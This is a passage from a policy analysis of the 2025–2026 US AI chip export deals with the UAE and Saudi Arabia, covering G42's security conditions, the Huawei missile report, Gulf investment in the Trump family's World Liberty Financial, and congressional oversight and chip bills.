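Four-fifths of the UAE's reported quota was for American companies, so the deals did not simply transfer chips from American buyers to foreign ones. This doesn't help startups much, because a small company that wants to buy its own chips for a site in Ohio has to compete for the same supply with OpenAI and Microsoft, which can build in Abu Dhabi.

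The administration had a further reason to sell quickly. Krishnan wrote that the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", and supporters of the deals warned that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. Warner and his colleagues replied that China could not, because its chips were worse and it made fewer in total than the deals offered. If they were right, the United States could have spent longer on the security terms without losing the customers.

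### Data centers moving abroad

The fourth objection was that American companies would build in the Gulf instead of in the United States. Warner and his colleagues warned that the country could come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it depends on Taiwan for chips and once depended on the Middle East for oil. Warren and Rounds (2025) compared AI with chip manufacturing, in which the American share of world production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12%. They blamed foreign subsidies for attracting AI companies overseas.

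In comments to Axios, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organization RAND, made a similar comparison, although he expected American companies to remain the biggest users of chips in the Middle East. He asked how much control the United States would have over servers "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert".

The administration's main answer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in July 2026, was the UAE's promise of matching investment in American data centers. If the UAE keeps the promise, the United States gets construction work and computing capacity it might not otherwise have had. But the promise does not determine where companies train their most advanced models, which was the main concern of Warren and Rounds. Relying on the region also looks riskier since Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the UAE.

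Warren and Rounds wanted the replacement for the Diffusion Rule to retain its security requirements for overseas data centers and its provisions encouraging companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for training frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) in the United States. They did not ask for the whole rule to be restored because they agreed with critics that it was "overly complicated and burdensome".

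On July 14, 2026, four days after BIS eased the controls on the UAE, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). He said it would focus on new rules instead.

### The security conditions

The promised American data centers are a response to the worry about offshoring. The other conditions deal with diversion and remote access.

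Officials mentioned the use of American operators more than any other security condition. Lutnick wrote on X that the government would authorize only data centers that worked with approved operators and cloud providers, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS. This condition helps prevent diversion because the operator controls both the building and the customers' accounts, and an American company has a great deal to lose by breaking American law.

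Later decisions weakened this assurance. In November 2025 Commerce let G42 and Humain buy chips for themselves, and since July 2026 G42 and Core42 have not needed a license. The July rule does not require them to use an American operator and contains no terms on customer screening or data center security. G42 may still have to meet such terms under the 2025 agreement between the two governments, but it is unclear whether the conditions on its earlier approval cover chips it buys without a license.

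Reports to BIS mainly protect against diversion, because the agency could use them to check that a buyer still has its chips. When the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said that BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but not what the companies had to report, how often, or what would happen if they broke the terms. Soliman (2026) argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the United States should codify its standards, partly because clear rules would encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

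The Regulated Technology Environment is G42's system for protecting American chips. G42, which developed it with guidance from the US and UAE governments, says it includes restrictions on who can enter the buildings and log in to the machines, background checks on staff, continuous logging, and separation of the controlled systems from others. Its controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, a US government cybersecurity standard. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* adds that the system involves regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. The restrictions on entry protect against theft, while the login controls and logs are more useful against remote access.

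G42 has since announced plans to verify the location of each chip and to use cryptography to track what its clusters are doing. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented". Location checks would make diversion much easier to detect. Tracking could show which account ran a program, but G42 would still have to investigate the customer to discover whether a Chinese company had opened the account through a front company.

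The public descriptions leave out the terms that would matter most in a dispute: the test for approving a cloud customer, the names of the auditors and the penalties for a breach. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested in 2025 that the administration might not even have settled some of the crucial terms. Less is known about the Saudi terms, since Commerce described Humain's obligations only in the same general words it used for G42's.

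### The report about Chinese missiles

G42 carries out many of these safeguards itself, so its record matters. On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, which China then used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, and American officials believed it would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

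The newspaper's sources did not establish that G42 knew what the Chinese military would do with the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that wanted tighter controls, called G42's involvement "unconfirmed" but still urged the administration to investigate and to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD included a response from G42.

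Even if the account is accurate, it concerns software that G42 supplied by 2022, before it promised to remove Huawei's equipment and before Microsoft invested. It suggests that G42 might pass sensitive technology to a Chinese partner without asking enough about how it would be used, which cloud providers also have to ask their customers. It is not evidence that China has used American chips in the UAE.

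The administration had been cautious about G42 until then. Middle East Eye, citing Bloomberg, reported that the initial license under the May agreement included no chips for the company. It also cited an earlier Wall Street Journal report that US officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access to chips. Less than four weeks after the Financial Times story, Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 chips to G42 and did not mention the allegation in its announcement.

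### Republicans in Congress

Many Republicans wanted looser controls than Biden's. In April 2025, a month before the Gulf deals, seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the Diffusion Rule, warning that American companies could lose "critical global partnerships", according to Freifeld.

Republicans who worried about China tended to ask for stricter terms. Besides a ban on Chinese access, the House select committee wanted agreements to limit total computing power instead of the number of chips, because 500,000 chips a year would provide far more of it as the chips improved. On the day Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus, the committee introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced chips and make manufacturers report diversion.

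Rounds and Banks, who sit on the Banking Committee, signed letters with Warren, but neither letter mentions the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The letters show that the two senators were worried about offshoring and smuggling, but not that they opposed the Gulf deals.

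## The Trump family's crypto company and the committee's demands for answers

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024 with the real estate developer Steve Witkoff and two of Witkoff's sons. After the election, Trump named Witkoff his special envoy to the Middle East. In May 2025, eight Senate Democrats complained about Gulf money in the family's cryptocurrencies. The public did not yet know that a fund backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had agreed to buy nearly half of World Liberty. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on January 31, 2026, and Democrats on the Banking Committee have since tried to find out whether it influenced the chip deals.

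### The 49% stake

Two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed the $500 million contract four days before Trump took office, according to Weiss (2026). Eric Trump signed for the family. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1. Senate Banking Democrats noted that Witkoff had gone to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Tahnoon in late 2024, and that two companies with Aryam in their names were founded about a week later, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi.

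Aryam paid $250 million, half the price, up front, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. Of that, $187 million reportedly went to two Trump family companies and at least $31 million to entities tied to the Witkoffs. That left at most $32 million for World Liberty and anyone else, so most of the first payment went to the existing owners and little went to financing the business. In July 2026, Warren put Trump's own gain from the deal at $263 million, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*.

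G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, took two of World Liberty's five board seats. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser and kept his job at G42. Xiao was therefore helping to run a company partly owned by the president's family while G42 wanted American export licenses.

### MGX and the stablecoin

World Liberty also issues a stablecoin called USD1, a digital token pegged to the dollar. A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar for each token, typically invests the money in safe assets such as government debt, and keeps the interest. It earns more when customers hold more tokens for longer.

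In early May 2025, about two weeks before Trump visited Abu Dhabi, World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. World Liberty owes that money to whoever holds the tokens, and it would have earned almost nothing if Binance had cashed them in immediately. But Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, including about $30 million for the Trump family.

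### The denials

When reporters asked Trump about the sale to Aryam, he said, "I don't know about it," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). He said his sons were handling the business. The White House counsel, David Warrington, told ABC News that Trump stays out of any business deal that could bear on his duties as president.

World Liberty confirmed the investment but said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved, according to a CNN story published by the television station KEYT. The company told ABC News it was "ridiculous and un-American" to hold a private business to a unique standard when it raises capital.

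If Trump did not know about the Aryam sale, it could not have influenced his decisions in 2025. It is harder for him to claim he did not know about the MGX transaction, because World Liberty announced it before he went to Abu Dhabi.

Witkoff's position is more awkward because federal conflict-of-interest law, which exempts the president, bars executive branch employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake unless they get a waiver. Bloomberg Law's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025) reported that he still owned part of World Liberty in September 2025. In a letter the next month, Sen. Schiff's office (2025) noted that the White House had not disputed that Witkoff had taken part in discussions about the chip negotiations and had urged colleagues to finish the deal. The White House had also not said whether he had a waiver. By February 2026,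 Warrington was telling CNN that Witkoff had divested.

### The ten policy actions

On June 23, 2026, the committee's Democratic staff published a list of ten policy actions since the Aryam sale that had benefited the UAE.

| Date | Action | Direct beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | A government panel clears G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chip company | G42 and Cerebras |
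| May 8, 2025 | Treasury announces faster reviews for some foreign investors | Foreign investors who qualify |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Chip buyers in most countries |
| May 13, 2025 | The State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale | The UAE's armed forces |
| May 14, 2025 | The US reaches a preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | G42 and American companies in the UAE |
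| May 29, 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its lawsuit against Binance | Binance |
| October 22, 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Zhao and Binance |
| November 19, 2025 | Commerce authorizes 35,000 chips for G42 | G42 |
| January 22, 2026 | MGX acquires 15% of TikTok's American business | MGX |
| February 23, 2026 | G42 announces its role in a State Department program on AI supply chains | G42 |

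The Democrats wrote that these decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. They were right to be cautious. Aryam bought its stake before the inauguration, so everything Trump did in his second term came after the purchase, and that order of events proves very little.

Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule for every country, including those that had not invested in World Liberty, after Nvidia, Microsoft and several Republican senators had campaigned against it. The November authorization covered Saudi Arabia's Humain as well as G42, apparently with the same limit, and the staff report does not allege that Saudi money went into World Liberty. A general policy of selling chips to rich Gulf allies would explain both decisions. However, Humain was a new company without G42's history with Huawei, so equal treatment may have been generous to G42.

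Some of the other items are also weak evidence, including the last, which is G42's own announcement. The Democrats connect Binance to the UAE partly because it was headquartered there as of December 2025, but the lawsuit ended and Trump pardoned Zhao before then. Those two decisions are more relevant to whether the administration rewarded Binance, which wrote the basic code for USD1.

The July 2026 export rule, issued after the staff report, fits the accusation better. It gave the UAE better terms than Saudi Arabia, and BIS promised, without explaining why, to look favorably on license applications involving MGX. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff. She added that the UAE was the only country in group A:5 that belonged to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through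 which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods.

However, BIS openly gave another explanation, saying that it was rewarding the UAE for supporting the American campaign against Iran. The headline of one Wall Street Journal article cited in Warren's footnotes makes the same connection. Either motive could explain why career staff were overruled.

Internal records would be better evidence. In their letter to Commerce's inspector general, House Oversight Democrats asked who initiated, reviewed and approved the UAE licenses. If an official who pushed for G42's license had discussed World Liberty with the Trump family, that would be strong evidence of influence. The accusation would be much weaker if the records showed that officials had decided on the chip sales before they knew about the money.

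In July 2026, Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family, according to Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). He did not answer when the congresswoman asked whether Lutnick had.

### Letters, a resolution and requests

In her August 5 letter, Warren asked Lutnick seven questions about the July rule. She requested copies of any analysis of the risk that people linked to China's military could use G42's chips, and asked whether the Energy, Defense and State departments had objected. She overstated G42's approval when she wrote that the company could get "other sensitive U.S. technology" without a license, because the approval covers only advanced computing items. Lutnick had no legal duty to answer, and it is unclear whether he replied.

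On February 5, 2026, Warren asked the Senate to pass S. Res. 598, which would condemn the UAE chip sales and call on Trump to reverse them. According to the Senate Banking Committee, she told her colleagues that Congress "needs to grow a spine". The resolution would carry more political weight than a letter, though neither would bind the president. The Republican-led Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

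Eight days later, Warren and Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examine the Aryam sale. CFIUS, which Bessent chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks and had cleared the Cerebras investment. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the senators argued that World Liberty collects personal data that a foreign government could exploit, such as customers' wallet addresses and approximate locations. They noted that the company was seeking a bank charter, which could give it more sensitive data.

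After a CFIUS review, the president can force a foreign buyer to sell what it bought. Here, Trump would be deciding whether to undo a sale that had enriched his own family. The senators wanted answers by March 5, but it is unclear whether CFIUS ever opened a review.

On June 23, Warren and four other ranking members asked five Republican chairmen, including Scott, to hold hearings on the Aryam sale. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they wrote that officials should explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when. The chairmen could ignore the request. Scott held a hearing on export controls in December, but it was about chips reaching China.

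People can decline an invitation from the minority, as Jensen Huang had already done when Warren invited him to a hearing on June 11. He replied in a letter from Nvidia (2026) that he was "unable to attend".

### The right to export records

The 2018 law gives Warren a stronger tool, the right to obtain export records. She used it on July 23, 2026, to demand records about the chip-factory loophole. The Senate Banking Committee reported that she set a deadline of August 7. It is unclear whether Commerce complied.

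That demand concerned chips reaching China, but the law covers "any information obtained at any time" under the regulations. This seems to include license applications for G42 and the reports it has to file. The right is less useful for learning why officials approved a sale, because a message from the White House to Lutnick is probably not information that Commerce obtained under the export regulations. The committee would probably need a subpoena to get such a message.

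### The December hearing and the Lutnick subpoena

By December 2026, Republicans were also angry with Commerce because of reports that Lutnick had delayed action against Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting chips. Bessent said publicly that his department and others agreed on restricting Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen".

Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Banking Committee on December 3. In his opening statement, Scott discussed smuggling and Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not mention the Gulf, and neither did Huang in his written testimony.

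Some of what came out is still relevant to the Gulf deals. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visiting its data centers and getting the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The episode shows the value of inspecting a customer's site in person. Nvidia has also developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips, but Huang conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

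The federal government may not have investigated chip smuggling very closely. When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the government had questioned him about it, he answered, "Not that I recall," according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

Kim raised a different problem, the industry's influence over the rules. He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that he had been able to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out and had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). It is unclear whether Teter helped shape the UAE rule.

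Lutnick had agreed to testify about Nvidia and then backed out, which led Scott to suggest a subpoena, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). After the White House got involved, Lutnick promised on December 2 to appear on December 17. At the end of Huang's hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear, and the committee approved the motion by voice vote. Lotz and Pantazi reported that nobody audibly objected and that Scott can issue the subpoena without another vote.

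Republicans also had leverage over Lutnick because senators could place holds on his department's nominees, delaying their confirmation. Tillis said Lutnick's reluctance had "cost him two more holds for Commerce positions".

Senators will probably focus on Megaspeed on December 17, but Warren could ask Lutnick her August questions in person, and Kim could ask whether he discussed the UAE with World Liberty. The subpoena is meant to compel Lutnick's testimony, but the committee would still need to obtain Commerce's internal records separately.

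### Three chip bills

Committee members Banks and Warren also proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed an earlier version in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but that vote alone did not make it law.

On July 10, 2026, the day BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, Warren described it as one of these countries of concern. She did not say how the bill defines the term. If the definition relies on group D:4, the bill no longer covers the UAE. If it names countries or uses another test, the move may not have affected whether the UAE is covered.

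Warren used the same phrase about the Chip Security Act, which she introduced in the Senate with Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton. The UAE's change of group would matter less here if the bill's location-verification requirement applies to exported chips wherever they go.

In June, Warren said the AI OVERWATCH Act, another bill from her and Banks, would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such a ban would not stop sales to G42, whichever group the UAE is in.

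At the June 11 hearing, David Feith, who had served on Trump's National Security Council, told Warren that Congress should pass the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH acts. Warren then asked Scott to schedule a markup that month, where the committee would amend and vote on the bills. Scott responded by asking whether she would yield the rest of her time, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

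### Democratic control in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January, they can set the Banking Committee's hearings, witnesses and markups, and they will have the votes to authorize subpoenas without Republican support. Warren is in line to become chair and could seek the Aryam contract, any ethics waiver for Witkoff, and Commerce's records on the July rule. In the House, Gregory Meeks, who signed Kamlager-Dove's letter to Lutnick, is the senior Democrat on the committee that handles export controls.

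The administration could still resist by claiming executive privilege over conversations with the president, and the Justice Department could decline to prosecute an official who defied a subpoena. Trump could also veto new export controls.

S. Res. 598 and any of the three bills that have not become law will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors who reintroduce the bills can name the UAE if they want to cover it. They will have about three months before G42's license-free status expires on April 6, unless BIS extends it.
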